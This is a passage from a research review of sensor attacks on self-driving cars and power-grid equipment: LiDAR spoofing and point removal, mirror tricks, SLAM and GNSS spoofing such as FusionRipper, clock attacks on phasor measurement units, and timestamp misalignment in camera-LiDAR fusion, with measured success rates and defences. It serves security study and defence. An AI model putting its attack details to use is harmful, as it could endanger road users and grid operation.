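Of the seven sensors, only the VLP-16 let an attacker choose the pattern of false points, an ability that all the earlier work on inventing objects had assumed. On the VLP-32c, false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. On sensors with random timing, the attacker cannot tell when the next pulse will leave, and an error of 100 nanoseconds puts the false point 15 metres from its intended position. The 19,182 points on the Livox sensor were therefore scattered noise that did not form a convincing car.

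Small random variations in timing still leave an attacker some control. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, which may require less randomness than stopping an attacker.

The stronger attack on the VLP-16 also weakens a defence based on occlusion. A solid object blocks laser light from reaching whatever is behind it. If a supposed car consists of 200 scattered points and the sensor still measures the road through it, software can reject the car as physically impossible. But an attacker who replaces nearly every point across the car's outline also removes the measurements of the road behind it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues warn that defences which rely on false objects looking unrealistic may fail for this reason, and cite the defence in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* as an example.

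### Hiding objects from newer sensors

Random timing is a poor defence against removal attacks, because an attacker who only wants to hide an object does not need to control where its points appear. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues introduced the high-frequency removal attack, which sends false pulses so often that at least one arrives during every measurement. The sensor then records the object's points at random distances, so the detector no longer finds a recognisable shape. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

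Fingerprints protected the Hesai XT32 and AT128 much better against this attack. In stationary tests reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), the attack removed at most about 20 per cent of their points. A third sensor, the Livox Mid-360, had a simpler fingerprint that did not stop the attack.

They then defeated the two stronger fingerprints with an adaptive version of the attack, which concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR scans the target. This puts more false pulses in each measurement, so some match the fingerprint by chance. The adaptive attack removed 100 per cent of the points in the targeted area from the AT128 and 96 per cent from the XT32. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98 per cent of measurements over 15 seconds.

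A more complicated fingerprint would make chance matches rarer, but the extra pulses would increase the laser's average power, which eye-safety limits restrict. Making each pulse weaker would offset the increase but shorten the sensor's range.

### Road tests at up to 60 km/h

According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), LiDAR spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aiming, exact timing and continuous contact. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested spoofing against a moving car on a private road, using a roadside device that automatically found and tracked the car's LiDAR from about 110 metres away.

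A person drove the car at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed, towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres beside the lane. A trained detector looked for the pedestrian in the data recorded by the LiDAR on the roof. The researchers used the ordinary removal attack against a Livox Horizon and the adaptive one against a Hesai AT128. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, and its attack columns are for 60 km/h.

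| Distance to pedestrian | Livox, no attack | Livox, attack | Hesai, no attack | Hesai, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Livox results are strong evidence that spoofing can work at road speeds. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack, but missed them 96 per cent of the time under attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues put the braking distance from 60 km/h at 20 metres, excluding reaction time. A half-second reaction time would add another 8 metres. During the attack, by the time this detector found the pedestrian reliably, the car could no longer stop before reaching them. Higher speeds did not make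 the attack less effective.

The Hesai results are less convincing at short range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, where a car at 60 km/h still has room to stop. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the decline at short range to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and then did not fire. They expect a better receiver to help but have not tested one.

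They also injected a false wall in front of the car as it drove at 60 km/h with the older VLP-32c. The attack produced an average of about 1,000 points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away. They concluded that hard braking would be inevitable, although this part of the experiment counted points and did not test the car's response.

A separate experiment did test the response, at much lower speeds, using a small self-driving vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR and Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

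In this setup, Autoware detected obstacles using an explicit rule that grouped neighbouring points into clusters, so the collision did not depend on a weakness in a trained model. Any software that relies on the LiDAR alone will miss an object whose points have vanished. The fast car in the study had a human driver and the self-driving vehicle was slow, so the study did not test the attack on a fast self-driving vehicle.

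The attack also assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the device was expensive. They informed companies that develop highly automated vehicles before publishing, and note that services such as Waymo's robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

### Detecting a removal attack and recovering from it

A removal attack hides an object but can be detected, because it fills part of the view with randomly scattered points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest measuring this randomness and slowing the car when it is suspiciously high. Slowing down makes a collision less likely, but it also lets an attacker hold up traffic.

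Recovering the hidden object is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the attacked points are almost pure noise, so processing the points alone cannot restore the scene. It proposes a neural network that works from the full waveform, the complete record of the light the sensor received over time. A LiDAR normally reduces this record to a few distances and discards the rest, which may include a weak genuine echo alongside the attacker's pulses.

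In *From Lab to Road* (2025), Suzuki, Sato and colleagues used the LiDAR waveform to detect spoofing. Most commercial LiDARs do not give the vehicle's software access to the waveform, so a carmaker could not add this defence through a software update alone. The LiDAR manufacturer would have to make the waveform available or build the defence into the sensor.

### Mirrors

A mirror can deceive a LiDAR without any electronics. If the mirror reflects the sensor's light away and no echo returns, the space looks empty. If the light hits another surface and returns by the same route, the sensor calculates that surface's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line. With a mirror 8 metres away and a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the wall appears 13 metres away, directly behind the mirror.

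Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects in a car park with an Ouster OS1-128, a newer sensor with 128 vertical channels. To remove an object from the data, they placed a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone disappeared at all four mirror angles, in two ten-second runs at each.

To create a false object, the researchers drove towards a set of mirrors from about 20 metres away at up to 8 km/h. False points appeared in every trial. The smallest mirror area produced a sparse cluster of points, while the largest, about 0.6 square metres, produced a dense one roughly the size and shape of a vehicle. The mirrors' angle affected how early the false object appeared and how long it lasted. In further tests, false objects of this kind triggered emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware. The mirrors cost about 60 US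 dollars.

Random timing and fingerprints cannot stop this attack, because the light comes from the LiDAR itself and returns with the correct timing and fingerprint. Checking whether an object moves plausibly from frame to frame may not help either. If the mirror and the wall it reflects both stand still, the false object stays in one place, as a parked car would.

A better clue is that the false object is visible only through the mirror. As the car moves, parts of the object disappear at the mirror's edges, and a camera shows a sheet of glass where the LiDAR shows open space. Yahia and colleagues discuss thermal cameras and sensor fusion as possible defences, but expect both to have limitations in practice.

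The removal test shows less than the road experiments. The mirror stood in front of the cone, so a car that drove on would have hit the mirror first. The vehicle was also stationary, and a moving vehicle's LiDAR would scan past the mirror from some positions. But glass buildings, wet roads and shiny cars reflect LiDAR light in the same way, so software that recognises reflections would be useful even without mirror attacks.

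### False positions from LiDAR

Many vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, the software lines up each new scan with the previous one or with a stored map, and takes the shift that gives the best fit as the vehicle's movement. When the vehicle builds its map as it travels, the whole process is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). False points can distort the fit and cause errors in the estimated movement.

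In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) tested LiDAR spoofing on real ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. The attack depended on choosing a place with few distinctive features, because walls, poles and corners normally constrain the position estimate.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, tried to remove that dependence. Matching software ignores points that seem to have moved too far between two scans, so their attack adds a false wall that moves gradually enough to stay within this limit. The wall is shaped so that all its points pull the estimate in a consistent direction. In simulations with a public dataset, they placed the attacker at 100 positions along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. A stationary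 false wall succeeded in 22.8 per cent of trials on average, and the moving wall in 87.2 per cent.

The physical test took place indoors, with a VLP-16 and a motion sensor on equipment resembling a small mobile robot. The success rate was close to 100 per cent for each of the three algorithms tested, based on 100 runs per algorithm on the same recorded data with different random starting conditions. The recorded attack therefore reliably misled the software, but the test does not show that 100 separate physical attacks would all have worked. The attacker needs to know the LiDAR's scan pattern, so random timing or fingerprints should limit the attack on newer sensors.

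Even a much smaller error can be dangerous. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, could take a car out of its lane.

Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not depend on external light. If their speed or direction estimates differ too much, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR position and calculates its movement from the inertial sensors until the attack ends. It then restarts SLAM. In simulation, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct and the check detected 97 per cent of the errors caused by spoofing. The researchers did not report a physical test of the defence.

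Two of the three algorithms attacked already combined LiDAR with inertial data, but the attack still worked on them. Sensor fusion did not prevent it because a false LiDAR reading still shifts the combined estimate. The defence uses the same instruments but gives different protection, because it cross-checks their readings while they are still separate and can detect a disagreement.

The inertial check is reliable only during a short attack, because small errors accumulate. If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.02 metres per second squared, the calculated position is off by 1 metre after 10 seconds and by 4 metres after 20. A slow attack could also stay below the alarm threshold, even though a false drift of 0.1 metres per second would exceed the 0.29-metre limit in three seconds. Setting the threshold low enough to catch it would cause more false alarms, and Nagata and colleagues found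 it difficult to choose the best settings for a route not known in advance. Satellite positioning offers another cross-check, but attackers can spoof that too.

An attacker can also disturb localisation by removing points from a LiDAR scan. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked three neural networks that match scans by their distinctive regions. They used copies of the networks to identify the regions that contributed most to the match, then covered the objects there with a material that absorbs infrared light. Hiding a few of these regions reduced the accuracy of all three networks and made the estimated position drift in Autoware.

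This attack does exploit what a trained model has learned. The networks give some regions much more weight than others, and an attacker with a copy of the network can find out which. Lao and colleagues suggest adversarial training and anomaly detection as defences. A simpler precaution would be to make the network spread its matches across the scene, so that no small group of objects matters too much.

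### Radar and cameras

Radar spoofing works much like LiDAR spoofing, except that the attacker has to imitate a longer and more complicated signal. The timing has to be just as precise, because radio waves travel at the speed of light. Miura and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a low-cost attack that used a replica of the target radar to falsify its distance readings.

A radar can defend against spoofing by changing its waveform unpredictably and rejecting any signal that does not follow the change. This makes it difficult to fake an object at a chosen distance, because the attacker would have to know the next waveform before receiving it. As with LiDAR, the defence offers less protection against attacks that hide real objects, because strong interference can mask a real echo without imitating it. The radar can still detect the interference and warn the rest of the system.

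Cameras cannot use either defence because they have no outgoing signal to randomise. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) used infrared laser reflections to interfere with traffic sign recognition. An infrared-sensitive camera would record a pattern on the sign that a driver would not see. A filter that blocks infrared light prevents this attack, but a camera that needs infrared light to see at night cannot use one all the time. The filter also does not stop attacks that use visible light, such as projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road.

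A projected pedestrian fails a check of physical consistency because it has no depth, so a LiDAR measures flat road where the camera detects a person. A car could use that disagreement to reject the image, but the same disagreement would occur if someone hid a real person from the LiDAR. A car that always relied on the LiDAR would ignore the projection but hit the real pedestrian. Braking in both cases is safer, although it lets anyone with a projector stop the car.

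Sato, Suzuki and colleagues consider fusion with cameras and radar helpful but far from sufficient, because researchers have found ways to attack each of these sensors. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker would have to deceive several sensors at once and make them agree on the same false object to get past a consistency check. The team's road tests attacked only one LiDAR.

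## Experiments on false satellite position and time signals

A vehicle can check a suspicious LiDAR position against satellite positioning, but only if the satellite signals are genuine. Researchers have used false satellite positions to drive a simulated car off the road, and false satellite signals to corrupt the clock of a real grid sensor. Both attacks exploit the way a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver calculates its position and the time together.

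### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. But the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, by an unknown amount b, which adds the same error to every distance:

measured distance = true distance + c × b

There are four unknowns, three for the position and one for the clock, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

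If an attacker makes every signal arrive one microsecond late, each measured distance grows by 300 metres. The receiver's calculation treats this shared error as a clock error, so a receiver in a substation can report the correct position while its time is one microsecond slow. Delaying the signals by different amounts also changes the reported position.

Civil satellite signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and their content is predictable. Encryption makes the military signal almost impossible to imitate, as Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler explain in *Going Up Against Time* (2012). *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) distinguishes attackers who generate a false signal from those who record a genuine one and retransmit it later at higher power. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signals gradually overpower the genuine ones, so the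 receiver's position and time do not jump.

Jamming is simpler than spoofing. The attacker transmits enough interference to drown out the satellite signals, and the receiver stops producing a position. Jamming can be dangerous and happens outside laboratories, as in the Gulf in 2026, but the vehicle or grid operator can usually tell that the signal is gone. A successfully spoofed receiver keeps producing plausible but false results.

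### Why sensor fusion can favour the false position

Combining satellite positions with data from LiDAR and inertial sensors should limit the damage from one false source. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on the sensor-fusion software in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The software uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. Although the filter is an explicit rule rather than a trained model, its errors carry over to any trained planner that uses its output.

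For a single coordinate, the filter moves its estimate towards a new reading by a fraction

weight = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the current estimate and R is the variance of the reading. It also rejects outliers. With the usual threshold, it discards a reading that differs from the estimate by more than 1.96 × √(P + R). The less certain the filter is, the more weight it gives to a new reading and the larger the discrepancy it accepts.

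| Simplified example | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the current estimate | 2 cm | 20 cm |
| Uncertainty of the satellite reading | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Weight given to the reading | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Largest discrepancy accepted | 20 cm | 44 cm |
| Largest shift from one false reading | 0.8 cm | 35 cm |

In the second case, the filter calculates after the update that its estimate is accurate to about 9 centimetres. Suppose the LiDAR now supplies the correct position, also with an uncertainty of 10 centimetres. This position differs from the estimate by 35 centimetres, but the filter now accepts differences of only up to 26 centimetres, so it discards the correct reading, leaving nothing to counteract the next false one.

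Shen, Won and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They searched for the false positions that would do the most damage over ten seconds. With artificial data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres, because the LiDAR corrected the estimate five times between satellite readings. On a real drive, the error stayed below the 0.9 metres needed to leave a local road in 76 per cent of the ten-second periods. But in 14 per cent of them it exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially, mostly when the filter and the LiDAR positioning were both unusually uncertain.

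### Success rates on recorded drives

An attacker cannot observe the filter's uncertainty directly. In FusionRipper, an attack by Shen, Won and colleagues, the attacker therefore follows the car, introduces a small false offset and watches how the car moves. If the car starts to drift, the filter is probably vulnerable, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. The car steers in the opposite direction to the offset because its controller corrects for an apparent departure from the centre of the lane.

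They tested the attack on six recorded drives, one released by Baidu and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. They had no suitable LiDAR map for the KAIST drives, so they assumed that the LiDAR always gave the correct position, which made the attack harder. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when it could continue for two minutes, counting every possible starting moment in each drive.

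| Goal | Sideways error needed, local road / motorway | Lowest success rate on any drive | Average success rate | Average with settings learned on other drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the road | 0.9 m / 1.9 m | 97% | 98.6% | 84.2% |
| Enter the oncoming lane | 2.4 m / 2.9 m | 91% | 95.9% | 80.7% |

Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. The last column is the better guide to a real attack, because the other success rates use whichever settings worked best on each drive, whereas a real attacker would have to choose the settings in advance by practising on cars of the same model. Success also depended heavily on strategy. On the Baidu drive, random false positions took the car off the road in only 3.7 per cent of trials, compared with 98 per cent for FusionRipper.

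The whole study used recorded data and simulation. Shen, Won and colleagues wrote the false positions into the software and transmitted no radio signals, citing cost and legal restrictions. When they added Apollo's steering response to the Baidu recording, the success rates barely changed. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

These tests differ from a road attack mainly in precision. FusionRipper assumes that the attacker can track the moving car and set its satellite position to within a few centimetres. When the errors were three times as large as expected, up to about 17 centimetres, the success rates on the Baidu drive fell to 84 per cent for leaving the road and 74 per cent for entering the oncoming lane. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that real spoofing is often accurate only to about a metre, far outside the range tested.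 The results show a weakness in the fusion method, but not how often an attacker in a following car could exploit it.

### Follow-up studies and cross-checks

The same group repeated the attack on four KAIST drives, three of them not used in the first study, and succeeded in at least 98 per cent of cases on each. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shen, Luo and colleagues used these attacks to test a defence based on lane markings. A camera measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and the software compares this with the distance implied by the fused position. In normal driving the two differed by less than 0.6 metres. The defence detected every attack on the recorded drives without a false alarm, usually before the position error reached half a metre.

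A car that detects the attack and brakes, but continues to steer by the false position, may still leave its lane before it stops. On one motorway recording, more than 75 per cent of attacks still succeeded against this simple response. The full defence combines the two positions while the car brakes and gives less weight to whichever is pulling the car further sideways. With this method, every car stopped within its lane.

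Shen, Luo and colleagues also ran the defence on a full-size self-driving test vehicle in a car park, at 2 and 4 metres per second. The vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre with the defence on, but drifted more than 2 metres without it and had to be stopped by remote control. They again added the false position in software, and they took the lane markings from the map instead of a camera. The test therefore shows that the steering response works on a real vehicle, but not that a camera would have supplied the right information.

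Other groups have since found the same kind of weakness. *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (2025) reports a different attack that gets past the filter's outlier test and takes a car off the road. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues showed in *The Ghost Navigator* that an attacker can manipulate the output of fused localisation, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*.

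Aldeen and colleagues propose comparing manoeuvres instead of coordinates. They trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to describe what the car is doing from camera images, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. If the model detects a right turn while the satellite positions imply a left turn, the system raises an alarm. They recorded drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, then added false positions to the recordings. The model identified every false turn, every case of false movement while the car was stationary, and 88 to 93 per cent of cases in which the reported position froze while the car kept moving.

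This would be a poor defence against FusionRipper, because a car that drifts 2 metres sideways would still be described as driving straight ahead. Aldeen and colleagues explicitly exclude drift attacks that leave the manoeuvre unchanged.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a neural network for detecting gradual attacks. The network compares the distance travelled according to satellite signals with the distance according to the car's own motion sensors, and tracks how the difference changes over time. On two real driving datasets, it achieved F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. In the second dataset, it detected the start of an attack within four readings, but that dataset contained only two attack starts.

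### How a time error becomes an angle error

The voltage on a grid passes through 360 degrees in each cycle. If a phasor measurement unit's satellite clock is wrong by Δt seconds on a grid with frequency f, the error in the angle is

angle error = 360° × f × Δt

The international standard for these units limits the total vector error, the length of the difference between the measured and true phasors divided by the length of the true one. The limit is 1 per cent. If the magnitude is correct and only the angle is wrong, an error of 1 per cent corresponds to 0.01 radians, or 0.573 degrees. On a 60 Hz grid, the clock reaches this limit when it is wrong by

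0.573 / (360 × 60) = 26.5 microseconds

On a 50 Hz grid, a timing error just over 31.8 microseconds can put a phasor measurement unit outside its standard, though an error that small would not matter in most equipment.

### Spoofing tests on phasor measurement units

*Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks* (2012), by Shepard and colleagues, describes tests of GPS spoofing on real equipment. Two phasor measurement units in the same room measured the same voltage. One took its time from genuine satellite signals, while the other used a receiver exposed to both genuine and false signals, first through a cable and then over the air inside a shielded tent. Any large difference between the phase angles the two units reported had to come from the spoofing.

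| Time since the start | Difference in angle |
|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | Less than 0.1 degrees; the attacker controls the receiver |
| About 11 minutes | 0.573 degrees, the limit in the standard |
| About 14 and a half minutes | 10 degrees |
| After the false signal ended, at about 23 minutes | More than 70 degrees before recovery |

The attack proceeded slowly for its first ten minutes to avoid detection, although this receiver did not check for spoofing. The most useful finding, made by accident, was that the false time outlasted the false signal. When the researchers removed the signal, the receiver lost contact with the satellites and ran on its internal clock for about half an hour, starting from the false time. A warning appeared on the receiver's front panel, but the phasor measurement unit continued to treat the time as valid.

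Saadedeen and Pal (2021), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on Phasor Measurement Units*, repeated the basic attack in a shielded enclosure with inexpensive, widely available radio equipment. A small phasor measurement unit accepted the false signal and reported a false location. The experiment is weaker evidence about grid measurements than the 2012 test because Saadedeen and Pal inferred the effect on the angle from earlier work rather than measuring it. It does show that the attack no longer needs a specially built transmitter.

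Whether the control centre would notice depends on its other measurements. *Undetectable GPS-Spoofing Attack on Time Series Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (2022) argues that an attacker can shift the clock by a tiny amount every second, so that each change passes the residual test while the total error grows large. But other measurements can still reveal the total error. In the three-bus example, a clock error of 265 microseconds at bus 3 on a 60 Hz grid changes the reported angle from −0.20 to −0.30 radians. Ordinary power meters would still show a flow of 0.20 from bus 1 to bus 3, which contradicts the new angle. The slow attack is therefore most dangerous where the estimate relies on phasor measurement units with little independent data to check them.

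### Which grid functions would act on a false angle

False time signals would hardly affect ordinary frequency control. A generator's governor measures frequency locally, and even a clock that drifts by 10 microseconds every second changes the measured frequency on a 60 Hz grid by only 0.0006 Hz. The functions at risk are those that compare angles or event times at distant places.

Shepard and colleagues describe an automatic control system already in service in Mexico, on the link between Angostura and Chicoasén. The phase angle between the two ends stayed below 7 degrees in normal operation and after the loss of one of the two main lines, but rose to 14 degrees when both failed. The operator therefore set the system to disconnect hydroelectric generators when the angle exceeded 10 degrees. A false offset of 10 degrees, which the laboratory attack produced in under 15 minutes, could disconnect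 them unnecessarily. An offset of 7 degrees in the other direction would reduce the measured angle after a double failure from 14 degrees to 7, leaving the generators connected when they should be disconnected.

In the simulations in *Time Synchronization Attack in Smart Grid-Part I* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2012), false time also disrupted transmission-line fault detection, voltage stability monitoring and the location of disturbances. Saadedeen and Pal cite earlier work in which spoofing produced an angle difference of more than 7 degrees, enough to activate some load-shedding schemes. None of these functions needs a trained model. A learned controller that takes phasor angles as input would receive the same false values. Small errors upset the controllers tested by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that such a controller might react before an explicit threshold was crossed.

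In an older assessment reported in E&E News' *GPS vulnerabilities could open grid to hacks*, the US Department of Homeland Security found that the grid had enough redundancy to withstand most GPS disruptions. But it warned that spoofing several targets could cause significant outages, and that the risk could grow as operators relied more on phasor measurement units.

### Authenticated signals

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has a free service that lets civil receivers check part of its signal. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational in July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*, it authenticates the navigation message, which includes the data receivers use to calculate the satellites' positions. An attacker cannot produce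 a valid signature for a made-up message.

A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of the signals, which OSNMA does not authenticate. An attacker can therefore record a genuine signal and retransmit it slightly late, leaving the message and its signature intact. A receiver with a roughly correct clock can reject a day-old recording, but a delay of 26.5 microseconds is much harder to notice and is enough to violate the phasor standard. OSNMA does not stop jamming either.

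A second service will address part of this gap. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes how the service will authenticate the ranging signal, which receivers use to measure distance, on another Galileo frequency. The Centre was still completing the service's qualification at the time of publication. In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the Centre lists authentication of GPS navigation messages as a future addition.

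Aldeen and colleagues say that the vast majority of autonomous vehicles in service do not yet have receivers that can process the new authentication data. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) also restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems supplement it. A carmaker therefore cannot rely on a valid signature alone to show that a position is safe to drive by.

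### Antennas, other receivers and inertial sensors

A receiver with several antennas can check the direction of a signal, which a signature does not cover. Genuine signals arrive from different parts of the sky, while those from a single spoofer arrive from one place. This check also works against retransmitted signals, but it requires special antennas and precisely synchronised measurements, which many vehicles lack. A receiver with one antenna can detect an unexpected rise in signal strength, but reflections from buildings cause similar changes and many false alarms in cities.

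Substations do not move, so they can also compare signals from receivers placed far apart. Saadedeen and Pal propose placing three receivers about a mile (1.6 km) from the phasor measurement unit, in different directions, and raising an alarm if at least two disagree with the unit. That distance assumes the spoofer's transmitter is weak, and a stronger one would require wider spacing. Comparing clocks to within 26.5 microseconds over a radio link also requires knowing the link's latency at least that accurately.

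Inertial sensors suit vehicles better. Aldeen and colleagues cite a monitor that adds up small differences between satellite and inertial positions and can detect deviations of a few centimetres in less than 60 seconds, but FusionRipper typically succeeded in half that time. Inertial sensors also do not protect against an attack that changes only the time, because such an attack leaves a substation's reported position unchanged.

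### Holdover clocks and time by fibre

A holdover clock keeps time when the satellite signal is missing or untrustworthy. If it gains or loses one nanosecond per second, its error reaches 26.5 microseconds after 7.4 hours. A clock a hundred times more stable takes about a month to drift that far. This gives an operator plenty of time to deal with jamming.

To resist spoofing, the clock has to stop following satellite signals before false ones pull it away from the true time. In the test by Shepard and colleagues, holdover preserved the false time because it began after the attack had succeeded. A better design uses the stable clock as a check and rejects any satellite time that drifts faster than the clock could. If the clock is accurate to one part in a billion, an attacker would need hours, not 11 minutes, to violate the standard undetected. The receiver also has to pass its alarm to the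 phasor measurement unit, which it did not do in the test.

Operators can also send time to substations through optical fibre, which a radio transmitter cannot interfere with. The usual method measures a message's round-trip time to the substation and assumes that each direction takes half the total. If an attacker delays only one direction by 53 microseconds, the substation's clock is wrong by 26.5 microseconds. The network therefore needs protection against delay as well as falsified messages, and the central clock needs a time source that does not depend entirely on the same satellites.

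## Experiments on delayed and shared data in vehicles

Cars distribute time to their sensors over a wired network, much as fibre links carry it to substations. The camera, LiDAR and radar stamp their data with this shared time, and the fusion software uses the timestamps to decide which measurements belong together. An attacker who corrupts the timestamps can therefore mislead a car without altering the measurements. When cars also exchange data by radio, messages may arrive late or come from dishonest senders.

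### How a car pairs camera and LiDAR data

A camera typically records 30 to 60 frames a second and a LiDAR 10 to 20, so a frame and a scan rarely coincide exactly. The fusion software keeps a short queue of recent data from each sensor. For each camera frame it finds the LiDAR scan with the nearest timestamp, and it accepts the pair if

|camera timestamp − LiDAR timestamp| ≤ tolerance

This rule does not depend on the content of the data. If an attacker takes a scan from 0.1 seconds ago and gives it the current timestamp, the software calculates a time difference of zero and combines the old scan with the new image.

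At 30 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres in that tenth of a second. The old scan therefore shows a parked car ahead 3 metres too far away, and an oncoming car travelling at the same speed 6 metres too far away. A car ahead moving at the same speed as the victim appears in the right place. The error depends on relative speed, so it is largest for the objects the car is approaching fastest.

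With an honest timestamp, the software could discard the late scan or correct it for the car's own motion.

### Measuring the damage to trained models

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) named this attack DejaVu in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* and tested it on three trained models that combine camera and LiDAR data. MVXNet and BEVFusion detect objects, while MMF-JDT also tracks them from frame to frame. The team tested MVXNet and MMF-JDT on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe with about ten LiDAR scans a second, and BEVFusion on nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore.

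The table shows mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses objects, reports objects that aren't there or gets an object's position wrong.

| Model | Object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88.5% |
| MVXNet | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 | 60.9% |
| MVXNet | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55.1% |
| BEVFusion | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | 65.6% |
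| BEVFusion | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35.1% |
| BEVFusion | Motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 | 38.6% |

Delaying the camera by one frame had almost no effect on MVXNet but lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4 per cent. Both detectors evidently rely on LiDAR to locate objects.

An 88.5 per cent fall can include cars detected in the wrong place as well as cars missed altogether. A detection counts only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one. If the box for a 4-metre car is 3 metres out along the road, the overlap is only a seventh of the area that the two boxes cover together. Shahriar and colleagues' illustration shows some objects missing and others displaced towards their earlier positions. Any detector, trained or not, would displace objects in this way if it took their positions from an old scan.

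BEVFusion did worst when both sensors were one frame late. Its score for cars fell by 89.2 per cent, even though the image and the scan matched each other. Old data harmed this model more than mismatched data did, and a fresh camera image partly made up for a late scan. "One frame" could mean a twentieth of a second or half a second, because the nuScenes LiDAR records 20 scans a second but the dataset has labels for only two moments a second.

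Tracking depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay reduced MMF-JDT's tracking accuracy for cars by 73 per cent, on a measure that counts missed objects, false objects and confused identities. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that image texture helps the model tell cars apart better than sparse LiDAR points do.

When both sensors were late by the same five frames, tracking accuracy fell by only 1.4 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when the delays were random. Equal delays could still be dangerous, because the car would be tracking objects consistently in an outdated scene. Five frames are half a second, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres.

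### From recorded data to a network and a simulated car

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether an attacker could produce such mismatches on a real network. Their hardware-in-the-loop test used automotive Ethernet, the wiring that carries large amounts of sensor data in many modern cars. Two small computers replayed KITTI images and scans, a third paired them, and a fourth acted as the attacker. The attacker took control of the clock that the other computers followed and repeatedly set it back, without sending any sensor data.

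Each time, the sensor computers briefly stopped sending data, then resumed at slightly different moments. The third computer kept accepting pairs whose timestamps differed by less than its tolerance of 0.1 seconds, although the true difference was sometimes larger. This shows that the attack works on real network equipment, but the test measured only the mismatch, and no vehicle responded to it.

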